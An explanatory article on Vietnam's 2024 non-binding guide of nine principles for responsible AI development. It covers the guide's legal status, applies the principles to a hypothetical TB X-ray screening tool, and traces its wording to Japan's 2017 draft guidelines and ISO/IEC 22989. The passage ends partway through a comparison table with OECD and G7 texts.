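# Vietnam's Decision 1290/QĐ-BKHCN on responsible AI research and development

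## What the decision is and whether anyone must follow it

In Decision 1290/QĐ-BKHCN, dated 11 June 2024, Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology issued a short guide to the responsible development of artificial intelligence (AI). The guide sets out nine principles, covering matters such as transparency, safety and privacy, for people and organisations that research, develop or supply AI systems. The business outlet VnEconomy, in *9 nguyên tắc nghiên cứu phát triển hệ thống AI*, reported that it was the country's first guidance of its kind. The guide is soft law, meaning that it officially recommends conduct but does not legally require it. A binding AI Law has been in force since 1 March 2026.

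### Who issued it, and on what basis

The decision has three short articles. Article 1 issues the guide, marked Version 1.0, Article 2 puts the decision into effect from the day of signing, and Article 3 names those responsible for implementing it. Deputy Minister Bùi Thế Duy signed on the minister's behalf, after a proposal from the head of the ministry's High Technology Department. Kon Tum province's science department has posted the full Vietnamese text, Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology's *Hướng dẫn một số nguyên tắc về nghiên cứu, phát triển* (2024), but that copy leaves the number and day blank. *Vietnam*, by the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, and *Vietnam*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, both give the number as 1290 and the date as 11 June 2024.

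The preamble presents the decision as a step in carrying out Decision 127/QĐ-TTg of 26 January 2021, the national AI strategy to 2030. The strategy, available in English as *The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Research, Development and Application Through 2030* (Ministry of Science and Technology, 2021), is mostly a plan for growth. Its targets for AI research, development and application are for Vietnam to rank in the top five in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, and the top 60 in the world by 2025, then the top four and the top 50 by 2030. On one measure, Vietnam had already met the 2025 target when the guide came out. Báo Trà Vinh (2024), a provincial newspaper, cited an Oxford Insights index for 2023 that ranked the country fifth in ASEAN and 59th in the world. However, that index scores governments' readiness for AI rather than countries' research and industry.

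The strategy's first orientation, on law, calls for an "open legal framework" that supports AI and a "human- and enterprise-centered approach" that avoids abuse of technology and infringement of people's lawful rights. The guide also addresses people's rights.

The strategy also made the Ministry of Science and Technology the lead body for implementation, but the ministry's own legislative task covered only industrial property rights. The strategy assigned legal documents on privacy and human rights to the Ministry of Public Security, those on legal liability to the Ministry of Justice, and standards for AI product formats to the Ministry of Information and Communications. It did not assign anyone to write general principles for developers. This may be part of why the Ministry of Science and Technology chose guidance, which it could issue alone, though it gave different reasons in 2024.

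### How the guide is built

The guide has six numbered parts: an overview, aims, scope, addressees, terms and the principles themselves. In the overview the ministry sets out six basic viewpoints, which explain its approach and ask nothing specific of anyone:

1. AI should serve a human-centred society in which everyone shares the benefits.
2. The benefits and risks of AI systems need a reasonable balance. Research and innovation bring out the benefits, while developers reduce the danger to the lawful rights and interests of others.
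3. Policy should stay neutral between technologies, so that rapid technical change does not unsettle developers.
4. For now, official documents may take the form of non-binding guidance, with standards and practices that build on international recommendations.
5. Stakeholders should discuss AI systems with one another in every field, however much the uses and risks differ.
6. The ministry will keep studying and updating the principles.

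The decision aims to interest people in responsible AI, promote safe development and use while minimizing harm, and encourage developers to share experience. The ministry links sharing experience to trust, and believes that research and development in Vietnam will become easier if users and society trust AI.

The decision covers public agencies, science and technology organisations, companies and individuals that research, design, develop or supply AI. It sets no size threshold, list of sectors or minimum level of risk, so a student project and a national payment system both fall within its scope.

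### What the main terms mean

Part 5 defines ten terms: artificial intelligence, AI system, model, accountability, transparency, risk, bias, developer, user and stakeholder. A few of these definitions determine who should read the principles and how broadly they apply.

An AI system is a technical system that produces outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people define. According to a note, such systems may use many techniques and work at different levels of automation. The definition covers a chatbot as well as a program that only forecasts demand for a warehouse manager who places every order manually.

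The guide uses "developer" more broadly than usual, to include anyone who researches, develops or supplies AI systems. A distributor that sells a foreign company's AI system in Vietnam is therefore a developer, even if it wrote none of the code. "User" is also broad, covering both end users and third parties that offer services or systems built on AI.

These two definitions overlap. For example, a company that sells a customer-service chatbot built on a licensed language model is a user in relation to the model's maker. It is also a developer, because it supplies an AI system to its own customers. The guide has no rule for dividing the work between this company and the model's maker. Under the ninth principle, developers should cooperate closely with "providers" (*nhà cung cấp*), a term that part 5 does not define. The more cautious reading is that the chatbot company has both roles and should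 apply the principles to whatever it supplies.

A person who is affected by an AI system but never operates it, such as a loan applicant scored by a bank's software, is not a user, but several principles protect them as a "third party". The applicant is also a stakeholder, a term that covers anyone who can influence a decision or action, can be affected by it, or believes they are affected by it.

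In the guide, a system is transparent when suitable information about it is available to the relevant stakeholders. This information may include the system's features, performance and limits, its design goals and assumptions, its data sources and how people labelled the data. Under the same definition, unsuitable disclosure of some aspects may breach security, privacy or confidentiality requirements. A developer can therefore meet the definition without publishing source code or training data, but can also easily excuse publishing very little, because the guide has no test for what counts as suitable.

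The decision defines accountability as being able to answer for an AI system's actions, decisions and performance. This is a duty to explain and doesn't cover compensation, so other law determines whether a developer owes money to someone its system has harmed.

### The nine principles

The table lists the principles in the guide's order, with their paragraph numbers. The last column shows the five headings Baker McKenzie used to summarise them for English-speaking clients.

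| Paragraph | Vietnamese title | Translation | Heading in Baker McKenzie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Tinh thần hợp tác, thúc đẩy đổi mới sáng tạo | Spirit of cooperation, promotion of innovation | Collaboration and innovation |
| 6.2 | Tính minh bạch | Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
| 6.3 | Khả năng kiểm soát | Controllability | Controllability, safety and security |
| 6.4 | An toàn | Safety | Controllability, safety and security |
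| 6.5 | Bảo mật | Security | Controllability, safety and security |
| 6.6 | Quyền riêng tư | Privacy | Privacy and human rights |
| 6.7 | Tôn trọng quyền và phẩm giá con người | Respect for human rights and dignity | Privacy and human rights |
| 6.8 | Hỗ trợ người dùng | User support | Accountability and user support |
| 6.9 | Trách nhiệm giải trình | Accountability | Accountability and user support |

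Controllability means the ability to monitor, correct and stop a system. The five headings are a fair summary, but using them as a checklist is risky because one of them merges safety and security. In the guide, safety concerns harm to life, body and property, while security concerns attacks, accidents and the protection of information, and each has its own list of steps. A developer working from the merged heading could complete one list and believe both were done.

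### Whether it binds

Article 3 makes the heads of the ministry's units and "related organisations and individuals" responsible for implementing the decision. A company that read only the page containing Article 3 could conclude that it had to comply.

However, the guide that Article 1 issues determines what there is to implement. In part 3 the ministry recommends that people consult and apply the principles voluntarily, and in part 4 it encourages the addressees to apply them. The fourth viewpoint allows for documents without binding force, and the overview uses the term "soft rules". Article 3 may still matter inside the ministry, because its unit heads answer to the minister. An outside company is free to decline, because the guide only encourages it to apply the principles.

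The verbs also suggest that the principles are not binding, with one exception. Vietnamese has *phải* for "must", *cần* for "need to" and *nên* for "should". The nine principles use *phải* only once, in paragraph 6.7, which says developers of systems that involve people must pay special attention to respecting those people's rights and dignity. Even this only requires attention, which is hard to check. For concrete measures against discrimination, the same paragraph uses *cần* and adds "as far as possible". The verbs alone don't settle the question, because *cần* does express necessity. A translator could reasonably write "must ensure" where the ministry wrote *cần đảm bảo*, so English versions can look stricter than the original.

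The decision's legal form is stronger evidence. In Vietnam, only a fixed list of document types can set generally binding rules. Under the 2015 Law on Promulgation of Legal Documents, which applied in June 2024, a minister makes such rules by circular (*thông tư*), and a minister's decision is not on the list. The National Assembly passed a new law on 19 February 2025 that replaced the 2015 law from 1 April 2025, according to *Đề cương giới thiệu Luật Ban hành văn bản*, an outline by the Tuyên Quang provincial justice department (Sở Tư pháp tỉnh Tuyên Quang). Under the new law, ministers still make such rules by circular.

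Legal documents in this strict sense include their year of issue in their number, which allows a quick check. Decree 28/2023/NĐ-CP, which the preamble cites for the ministry's powers, includes the year, but Decision 1290/QĐ-BKHCN does not.

The decision also has no enforcement mechanism. It sets no penalties, names no supervisor, and creates no register or certificate. A firm that ignores all nine principles commits no offence under the decision, and a firm that advertises its compliance is relying on its own assessment. The principles could still become binding through a contract, such as a hospital's purchase contract that requires the supplier to follow them.

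The guide was optional, but developers still had to follow existing law. Under the guide, they are to comply with official rules on information security (paragraph 6.5) and apply current rules on privacy (paragraph 6.6). In June 2024 those rules included the government's Decree 13/2023/NĐ-CP on personal data, in force since July 2023. A developer that skipped a recommended step departed from good practice, but it broke the law only if it also violated a binding rule, for example by mishandling personal data in breach of the decree.

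### Why the ministry began with soft law

Báo Trà Vinh reported the ministry's reasoning six days after the decision. The ministry argued that AI brings risks that call for action now and that someone has to balance the economic, ethical and legal interests, so specialist agencies should write standards and guidance even if these are not binding. It added that developers, service providers and users who exchange good practices will agree more, which raises the benefits of AI and helps control the risks. It also promised to revise the principles as circumstances change.

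Bùi Thế Duy said the advice is aimed at developers because questions of ethics and responsibility arise at every stage of development, from writing algorithms and collecting data to building applications. People therefore have to consider them from the start, he argued in VietNamNet's *Vietnam makes efforts to promote responsible AI development*.

This is mainly an argument about timing. A ministry can revise guidance faster than a statute, so if it expects the technology to change quickly, guidance lets it avoid fixing duties that may soon be unsuitable. The argument is weaker on whether developers will act on advice that costs them money. SGGP's *Vietnam prioritizes human-centered development of artificial intelligence* (2024), an English-language news report, is poor evidence of an independent consensus. It attributes to "most experts" the view that documents should be optional at this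 stage, but it names none of them, and its wording follows the guide's fourth viewpoint almost phrase for phrase.

Doubts about enforcement came up at a December 2024 workshop in which Bùi Thế Duy took part. The workshop discussed a separate draft of seven principles by researchers at the law university of Vietnam National University, Hanoi, who also intended it as soft law. Bavutex's *Mở ra nhiều cơ hội mới về quản trị* (2024) reported that the delegates agreed with the soft approach but wanted a mechanism for putting the principles into practice, so that someone could assess their real effect. The same objection applies to the June guide. It doesn't ask developers to report anything, so the ministry has no routine way of learning who follows it.

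## How to apply the nine principles to an AI system

In this hypothetical example, a company supplies a provincial hospital with an AI tool that reads chest X-rays and flags suspected tuberculosis (TB). Patients whose X-rays are flagged give a sputum sample for laboratory testing, and the others go home unless a doctor has other grounds for concern. In the guide's terms, the company is the developer, the hospital and its doctors are users, and the patients are third parties.

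The guide from Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology does not list documents to keep, so a company has to decide what would show that it followed a principle. The company would also work through the principles in a different order from the guide's, starting with controllability, because that principle covers testing.

### Testing before release

Under paragraph 6.3, developers should assess in advance whether the system meets its technical requirements and the matching standards. One method the ministry suggests is a trial in a laboratory or test environment with safety and security measures already in place. The company could run the tool on the hospital's past X-rays of patients who have already had a sputum test, without showing the results to the doctors treating them.

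Suppose the trial covers 10,000 patients, of whom 200 have TB. The tool flags 180 of the 200, so its sensitivity (the share of ill people it flags) is 90%. It also wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 healthy patients, so its specificity (the share of healthy people it does not flag) is 95%. Only 180 of its 670 flags, or 27%, are correct. Healthy patients outnumber ill ones by 49 to 1, so even a 5% error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones.

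A figure of 27% is acceptable for screening. In WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025), a diagnostic test always follows screening, and the modelling target was for 5% of the people referred for that test to have TB. It would be dangerous for a doctor to treat a flag as a diagnosis.

Overall accuracy is less useful because a tool that never flagged anyone would be right for 98% of the 10,000 patients, while this tool is right for 9,490, or 94.9%. A hospital should therefore be careful with a single accuracy figure, such as the one in Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese student's AI model detects emphysema on X-rays with 92.2% accuracy* (2026). The hospital needs to know the sensitivity, the specificity and the number of ill people in the test.

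The trial also has to include sputum results for people whom the tool did not flag. Otherwise, the company cannot count the patients the tool missed. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) screened 52,835 people in Uganda with a similar tool. They did not test the 83% who scored below 0.1 on its scale of 0 to 1, so they had to assume how many of them had TB. At a cut-off of 0.1, the estimated sensitivity was 90% if 0.1% of the low scorers had TB, but 75% if 0.3% did.

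Outside evidence helps but doesn't replace a local trial. WHO has approved six software products for detecting TB after an independent evaluation, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, a repost of a WHO notice. But a tool's behaviour can depend on the X-ray machine. In *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial tool that scores images from 0 to 100 on X-rays from 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho. The cut-off that gave 90% sensitivity ranged from 7 to 39 across five machines, although the data for some machines included few people with TB.

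The best evidence of a prior assessment is a test report that specifies in advance which results would stop the release. Without such criteria, the company can call almost any result a pass.

### The repeated warning about training

In paragraphs 6.4 (safety), 6.5 (security), 6.6 (privacy) and 6.8 (user support), the ministry tells developers to bear in mind that training can change a system's outputs or its program. The wording goes back to a Japanese draft, the Conference toward AI Network Society's *国際的な議論のためのＡＩ開発ガイドライン案* (2017), which concerns systems that keep learning while people use them. If the X-ray tool retrained itself every night on the hospital's new images, the results of a test in March might no longer hold in June.

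The Vietnamese text mentions training in general, so it also reasonably covers a tool that stays fixed until the company retrains it and releases an update. An update can cause harm even if it makes the tool more accurate. Nzimande and colleagues found that version 7 of the commercial tool was more accurate than version 6, but the cut-off for 90% sensitivity fell from 52 to 21. The share of participants who scored above 52 fell from more than half on the old version to less than a quarter on the new one. A hospital that updated the software but kept its old cut-off would have missed many more ill people, and no error message would have alerted it.

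The company should therefore repeat its safety, security and privacy checks after each retraining and tell the hospital what changed. It could document this with a log that links every version to its test results and cut-off. If nobody can tell which version analysed a particular patient's X-ray, the company has not followed the warning.

### Safety, security and privacy

Paragraph 6.4 says developers need to ensure that a system does not harm the life, body or property of users or third parties, even through an intermediary. The X-ray tool touches nobody, but a patient can suffer if a doctor relies on a missing flag, so the principle applies. The ministry encourages developers to consult international standards and recommends a prior assessment of safety risks, along with two kinds of protection during development:

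- Inherent safety reduces the source of danger itself, such as the energy of a moving device. In software, the nearest equivalent is to limit what the tool can do. The company could let it add a flag but never cancel a test that a doctor has ordered.
- Functional safety adds a control that acts when something goes wrong, such as an automatic stop. The tool could refuse to score a blurred image and send it to a radiologist.

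Developers should also explain the designer's intentions to stakeholders. The guide's example is a robot that has to protect some people or property before others in an accident. For the X-ray tool, the equivalent choice is the cut-off, and the company should be able to explain why it accepted 20 missed patients and 490 false flags. The clearest sign of failure would be late diagnoses among patients the tool had cleared.

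Security (paragraph 6.5) starts with official information security rules and a separate prior assessment. Developers should also consider whether the system works as intended without unlawful interference, and whether it withstands physical attacks and accidents. They need to ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the information on which the system's security depends. In the hospital, confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the images or scores, integrity means that nobody can alter a result or the cut-off unnoticed, and availability means that staff can get results when they need them, including after a power cut. Good evidence would include an intrusion test, a record of every change to the cut-off and a recovery drill. One possible failure is a flag on the wrong patient's record.

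Paragraph 6.6 covers privacy of personal space (the peace of private life), personal data and the secrecy of communications. A health worker who visits a flagged patient at home could reveal the suspicion to neighbours, a copied image could expose personal data, and a result sent by text message could reach the wrong person. Besides following current rules, developers should assess privacy risks and effects in advance and build in protection from the design stage. They may also consult international privacy standards. Nzimande and colleagues protected privacy by removing names from the images, running the software offline and keeping the images out of cloud storage. To show similar care, the company could map where each image goes and who can open it. It would fail this principle if it kept patients' X-rays for later training without telling the hospital.

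### Bias, dignity and Vietnamese values

Beyond the special attention to people's rights and dignity, developers need to take measures under paragraph 6.7 against discrimination and unfairness that result from bias in training data. The tool's 90% sensitivity looks different once the company separates patients by age:

| Age | Ill patients | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 80 | 64 | 16 | 80% |
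| 65 and under | 120 | 116 | 4 | 97% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 20 | 90% |

The tool is six times as likely to miss an ill patient over 65 as a younger one, but a small trial could easily fail to show this. With 1,000 patients, the company would expect about 20 ill people, eight of them over 65, and one or two misses among those eight could be due to chance. Evidence for this principle therefore has to include results by group, with enough ill people in each to distinguish a real difference from chance.

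The cause of the gap also matters, because the paragraph mentions only bias in data. If the training images included few older patients, the company can add more. But Nzimande and colleagues point to a medical cause. They explain that older people more often have lung scars from past disease, which can look like active TB. The tool they studied had a 92% chance of scoring a random ill person above a random healthy one among people under 35, but only a 79% chance among those aged 60 or over. In their data the weakness showed up mainly as false alarms, whereas the invented tool misses older patients. Although a developer could argue otherwise, the paragraph should also cover gaps with a medical cause, because the guide defines bias as any systematic difference in how a system treats groups, and patients bear the harm whatever the cause.

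Developers also need to take precautions so that the system does not violate human values and social ethics under Vietnam's basic principles. The ministry gives an open-ended list of examples, with no test for any of them: patriotism, solidarity, self-reliance, compassion and loyalty (*nghĩa tình*), honesty, responsibility, discipline and creativity. Honesty and responsibility clearly apply here, for instance in keeping a result message from overstating what a flag means, but patriotism has no obvious bearing on an X-ray score. Because the recommendation is only to avoid violating these values, a short written review of the tool's messages and uses should be enough, though a chatbot that discusses history or politics would need a much longer one.

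### Explaining results and supporting users

Transparency (paragraph 6.2) applies mainly to systems that can affect life, body, privacy or property, so it covers the X-ray tool. Developers should be able to identify the system's inputs and outputs and explain its analyses, as far as the technology and its use allow. A coloured overlay can show which part of the lung raised the score, but not whether the cause is TB or an old scar. The hospital can check whether the tool meets this principle by asking the company to reconstruct an old flag from the image, software version, score and cut-off. If the company cannot, the doctor has no way to challenge the result.

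Paragraph 6.8 covers helping users and giving them suitable choices. Developers should provide interfaces that give timely information for decisions, and consider default settings, easy-to-understand options, feedback, emergency warnings and error handling. The default cut-off is especially important because a busy hospital may never change it. Doctors should also learn from the screen or manual that about three in four flags are false.

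The same paragraph covers clear instructions, including conditions of use and ways to reduce risk. WHO recommends this kind of software for people aged 15 and over, so the manual should warn against using it on children under 15. Developers should also make the system easier to use for vulnerable people, such as elderly and disabled people. Most elderly patients will never operate the X-ray tool, but they may receive a printed result, which should be large and plain enough to read. A doctor with poor colour vision may need an overlay that does not depend on red and green. Trials with people from these groups would be better evidence than a statement that the design is accessible.

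Accountability (paragraph 6.9) involves more than writing the manual. Developers need to give users information that helps them choose and use a system, and should also describe its technical features, algorithms and safety mechanisms. They should listen to stakeholders and hold a dialogue with them, and share information with providers to solve problems during service. Carnimeo's *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* gives an example of such dialogue. It describes interviews and group discussions with staff, doctors, people who attended screening and community leaders in a Manila project run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. Community participants had mixed views on whether the "high-tech" tool was reliable. For the hospital, a record of such concerns and of what the company changed in response would be good evidence of accountability, while a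 complaints address that nobody answers would be weak evidence.

### Monitoring and stopping the tool

Under paragraph 6.3, developers should also monitor the system after release, with tools to assess it or to correct and update it following user feedback. They should prepare responses such as shutting it down or disconnecting it from the network.

The Manila project shows how correction can work. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) reports that the project started with a cut-off of 25, which matched the 35% of people radiologists had been referring for sputum tests. Two weeks later referrals had reached 37.5%, so the team raised the cut-off to 28. After eight more months of data and comments from staff, the team raised it to 32. Referrals then fell below 25%, while the share of screened people with confirmed TB fell from 4.9%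 to 4.2%. The change reduced the workload, but the project may have missed some people with TB, because those below the cut-off had no routine sputum test.

The invented hospital would have the same blind spot. It can count flags each day and would expect to flag about 6.7% of patients, so it should investigate a sudden fall to 2%. But a normal flag rate would not reveal the 16 missed patients over 65. To find them, the hospital would need to test a random sample of people without flags, or check later TB diagnoses against those patients' earlier X-rays.

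The ministry allows people or other trustworthy AI systems to carry out the response. A second program could stop the X-ray tool automatically when the flag rate jumps, but the guide does not define "trustworthy", so the company would have to test that program too. A named person should have the authority to stop the tool, and staff should practise going back to radiologists' readings. To control the tool, the hospital must be able to switch it off without first calling the company and waiting for a reply.

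### Working with other systems

The principle of cooperation and innovation comes first in the guide (paragraph 6.1), but the hospital would notice it mostly once the tool starts sending results to other software. Developers should consider how their systems connect and interact with others, both to increase the benefits and to coordinate the control of risks. They should:

- share the information that systems need to work together;
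- prefer national or international standards, where these exist;
- standardise data formats and open up interfaces and protocols, including those through which programs exchange data;
- watch for unintended events when AI systems interact;
- be open about licences and patent terms that affect connections, without giving up trade secrets.

These risks matter, for example, when the hospital changes supplier. The tool in Uganda scores images from 0 to 1, and the one in South Africa and Lesotho scores them from 0 to 100. If the hospital switched from the 100-point tool to the 1-point tool but its records system kept the old scale, a score of 0.9 would look almost normal even though it signals a high risk. Testing the new tool and the records system together on known images would catch the error. The company should keep the test results and a description of the data format that another supplier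 could use.

The paragraph also has two broader points, one on contributing to sustainable economic development and addressing social challenges, and one on cooperating to build Vietnam's AI community. Sharing lessons from the trial with other hospitals would fit both, but no one could measure whether a single product had failed to meet them.

### Where the developer has to choose

None of the nine principles contains a numerical threshold. The company could use WHO's minimum for a high-sensitivity screening test, which Sung and colleagues report as 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity. The tool meets this minimum on average, but its sensitivity for patients over 65 is only 80%. The guide has no rule on whether the average is enough or how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

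The company could lower the cut-off to find more ill people, but the tool would also wrongly flag more healthy ones. In Uganda, Sung and colleagues estimated that lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 raised sensitivity from 79% to 90% and cut specificity from 95% to 84%. Among 10,000 patients with 200 ill, the tool would find about 22 more ill people and wrongly flag about 1,100 more healthy ones, or roughly 50 needless sputum tests for each extra patient found. Lowering the cut-off only for older patients would narrow the age gap, but it could use up tests that would find more cases among other patients. When the researchers set cut-offs so that each group's borderline patients had the same 2% chance of a positive test, the cut-off was 0.89 for women aged 40 and over and 0.52 for younger women. A hospital short of tests would therefore have a reason to make the tool less sensitive for older people,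 while fairness seems to require the opposite here.

The phrase "as far as possible" also gives developers discretion over measures on security, privacy and discrimination. A company could say that it was not possible to collect more X-rays from older patients, when in fact it did not want to pay for them. It should at least record which options it considered, what each would have cost and who decided.

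Some principles also conflict, and the guide does not rank them. Collecting less data protects privacy but makes bias harder to find. Nzimande and colleagues needed patients' medical histories to discover that the newer version of their tool did much worse for people who had had TB before. Shutting the tool down protects patients from its errors but leaves X-rays unread if the hospital has too few radiologists.

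Openness can also weaken security, which is why the guide's definition of transparency includes a caveat. A full account, under paragraph 6.9, of how the X-ray tool detects altered images would help an attacker get past the check. The company could publish the tool's limits and its results by age, and give the sensitive details only to the hospital's security staff. It should not withhold the results by age for security reasons, because they would be of little use to an attacker and doctors need them to decide when they can safely trust a missing flag.

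## Where the principles come from and what the foreign models add

According to Báo Trà Vinh, the ministry based its recommendations on the experience of other countries and on the work of UNESCO, the UN, ASEAN, the G7 and the G20. The newspaper's list ends in an ellipsis and names no documents, and the guide itself cites no foreign text. VOVWORLD, the foreign service of Vietnam's state radio, reported that Deputy Minister Bùi Thế Duy spoke at a conference in Hanoi of rules that draw on many countries' experience and on UNESCO principles.

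None of these statements mentions Japan, but the wording of the nine principles is much closer to a Japanese text from 2017 than to anything the listed organisations adopted.

### The Japanese list

In April 2016, Japan hosted the G7's information and communications ministers in Takamatsu and proposed eight principles for AI research and development. The Japan Times reported beforehand that Japan's minister, Sanae Takaichi, would also call for deeper discussion at bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The meeting's handout, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, begins with transparency and user assistance and has no principle on collaboration.

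In July 2017 the same Japanese ministry published a revised list of nine principles for discussion at the G7 and the OECD. The principles were in a new order, with collaboration first. *AI R&D Guidelines*, the entry on this text in the OECD's policy database, gives each principle in one sentence. The table sets shortened versions of those sentences beside the guide's opening sentences, leaving out "developers should" and "developers need to".

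| No. | Japan, 2017 | Vietnam, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collaboration: pay attention to the interconnectivity and interoperability of AI systems | Cooperation and innovation: pay attention to the ability of AI systems to connect and interact |
| 2 | Transparency: pay attention to the verifiability of inputs and outputs and the explainability of judgments | Transparency: pay attention to the control of inputs and outputs and the explainability of analyses |
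| 3 | Controllability: pay attention to controllability | Controllability: pay attention to controllability |
| 4 | Safety: take into consideration that systems will not harm users' or third parties' life, body or property through actuators or other devices | Safety: ensure that systems will not harm users' or third parties' life, body or property, even through an intermediary |
| 5 | Security: pay attention to security | Security: pay attention to security |
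| 6 | Privacy: take into consideration that systems will not infringe users' or third parties' privacy | Privacy: ensure that systems do not violate users' or third parties' privacy |
| 7 | Ethics: respect human dignity and individual autonomy | Rights and dignity: pay special attention to respecting the rights and dignity of the people concerned |
| 8 | User assistance: take into consideration that systems will support users and give them suitable chances to choose | User support: ensure that systems will support users and give them suitable chances to choose |
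| 9 | Accountability: make efforts to fulfil accountability to stakeholders, including users | Accountability: fulfil accountability to stakeholders, including users |

Nine subjects can be ordered in 362,880 ways. Some orders are more natural than others, but two ministries are very unlikely to have arrived at the same subjects, order and phrasing independently. The guide also matches the 2017 list rather than the 2016 one, whose safety principle covered only lives and bodies. The 2017 list and the guide both add property. The guide's repeated warning about training, which also goes back to the Japanese draft, supports the same conclusion.

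The match is more striking given a different list from February 2024, when Bùi Thế Duy co-chaired a workshop at the law school of Vietnam National University, Hanoi. The school's account of the opening speeches, *Phát triển và ứng dụng trí tuệ nhân tạo có trách nhiệm*, lists six principles on which the world broadly agreed: serving people without harming them, working as designed, safety and security, fairness, protection of personal data and copyright, and transparency. If the ministry had simply written down that consensus four months later, the guide would probably have looked more like this list. The ministry would have had no obvious reason to make interoperability and user support, for example, separate principles.

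The borrowing is an inference from the wording, and no official source confirms it. The ministry may have used an intermediate text that had itself copied from Japan. It may also have counted the Japanese list as G7 material, since Japan wrote it for discussion at the G7. Ministry staff had a chance to hear about Japan's approach at the February workshop, where papers compared Europe, China, Japan and the United States. A deputy head of the High Technology Department, which later proposed the decision, joined the discussion.

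The Japanese version helps explain two phrases that are unclear in the guide alone. In the safety principle, "even through an intermediary" probably comes from "through actuators or other devices", meaning the moving parts of a machine. The Vietnamese phrase is broader, so a developer applying the guide should not limit it to moving parts. The transparency principle uses "control" (*kiểm soát*, which can also mean checking) where the Japanese version uses "verifiability", so the original aim was probably to let someone check the inputs and outputs afterwards.

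### What Vietnam changed

Several verbs are stronger in Vietnam's principles than in Japan's. Japanese developers should "take into consideration" that a system will not cause harm, whereas Vietnamese developers need to ensure it. The privacy and user support principles change in the same way, and under accountability "make efforts to fulfil" became "fulfil". The stronger verbs create no duty, but they give a buyer stricter wording to copy into a contract.

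The ministry added the promotion of innovation to the title of the first principle but did not change the opening sentence to match. Most of the principle's advice still concerns connections between systems, with little on how to innovate.

The seventh principle changed more. Japan's version protects human dignity and individual autonomy, which is a person's freedom to make their own decisions. Vietnam's version keeps dignity, adds rights and drops autonomy. Rights arguably include autonomy, but without the word, a developer has less reason to ask whether patients want software to read their X-rays at all. The eighth principle covers choice, but only for users, not for patients.

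The ministry has not explained the change. Japan itself kept the idea in its newer guidelines. In the November 2024 edition of *AI 事業者ガイドライン*, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) ask businesses to respect individual autonomy and not to offer AI that manipulates people's decisions or emotions without their awareness.

The list of national values, from patriotism to creativity, has no counterpart in Japan's one-line statements. According to VNU University of Law, its rector, Nguyễn Thị Quế Anh, argued at the February workshop that Vietnam has the latecomer's advantage of learning from others but cannot copy foreign policies and laws word for word. By that standard, the list is the guide's clearest adaptation to Vietnam, while most of the guide's opening sentences stay very close to the foreign original.

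### Definitions from an international standard

The definitions have a different source. Seven of the ten (AI system, model, accountability, transparency, risk, bias and stakeholder) closely follow ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terms from 2022. The standard is five years newer than Japan's list, so Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology must have combined at least two sources. The ministry had already published a Vietnamese version of the standard, *TCVN 13902:2023* (2023). The decision's definition of transparency even shares an awkward phrase with that version, a word-for-word rendering of the English "made available".

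The guide's definitions of AI, developer and user do not come from the standard's list of terms. The English original, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines AI as a field of research and development, while the guide defines it as a technology that aims to simulate human intelligence with machines. This difference matters little in practice because the principles concern AI systems, and the guide's definition of an AI system does follow the standard.

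More importantly, the ministry's guide keeps only the standard's short definition of accountability and leaves out two notes on it. According to the notes, accountability rests on an assigned responsibility, and one person or organisation answers to another through particular means and by particular criteria. A hospital buying the X-ray tool could use the notes to improve its contract by naming who at the company answers for errors, to whom, how and within what time.

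The standard also defines controllability, a term the guide uses but does not define, as a property that lets a person or another outside agent intervene in how a system works. It treats AI providers, producers and customers as separate roles, which could help a company that is both developer and user under the guide. The guide does not make these definitions apply, so companies that want to rely on them should agree on them in writing.

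### A model that Japan had already replaced

Japan's 2017 list was no longer a separate guideline when Vietnam issued the guide. Two Japanese ministries had merged it with guidelines on AI use (2019) and AI governance (2022) on 19 April 2024, less than eight weeks before the decision. METI's announcement, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024), gives the spread of generative AI as a reason for the change. The draft had been open for public comment since January.

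Japan's new guidelines have ten principles. Interoperability falls under innovation, controllability under safety, and user support under a wider "human-centric" principle, while fairness has its own principle. *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0"* (2024), an official summary by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and METI, also separates developers, providers and business users, whereas Vietnam's guide groups developers and suppliers together.

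Some of Vietnam's wording resembles this newer text. Both the guide's first principle and Japan's summary cover sustainable growth, social challenges and collaboration between sectors. The ministry may have consulted the new guidelines or their draft, but such phrases are common in policy documents, so the resemblance is much weaker evidence than the match with the 2017 list.

An older model can still be useful, because testing, security and privacy matter as much for a chatbot as for a robot. But its age may explain why the guide has no advice on fake images or false text, even though the guide's definition of an AI system includes systems that produce content. Japan has kept revising its own guidelines. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) lists version 1.01 from November 2024 and version 1.1 from March 2025.

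### What the OECD and G7 texts add

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five non-binding principles for everyone with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle. The G20's AI principles draw on it, so the ministry's reference to the G20 is also an indirect reference to the OECD text. The OECD last revised the Recommendation on 3 May 2024, shortly before the decision.

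The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* also builds on the OECD principles. It lists eleven voluntary actions for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. The G7 released it on 30 October 2023 (Crouse, 2023, *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*).

The table shows which safeguards each text includes, with the relevant paragraph or action.

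| Safeguard | Vietnam's guide | OECD principles | G7 code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping or repairing a system | Yes (6.3) | Yes (1.4) | In general terms (action 2) |
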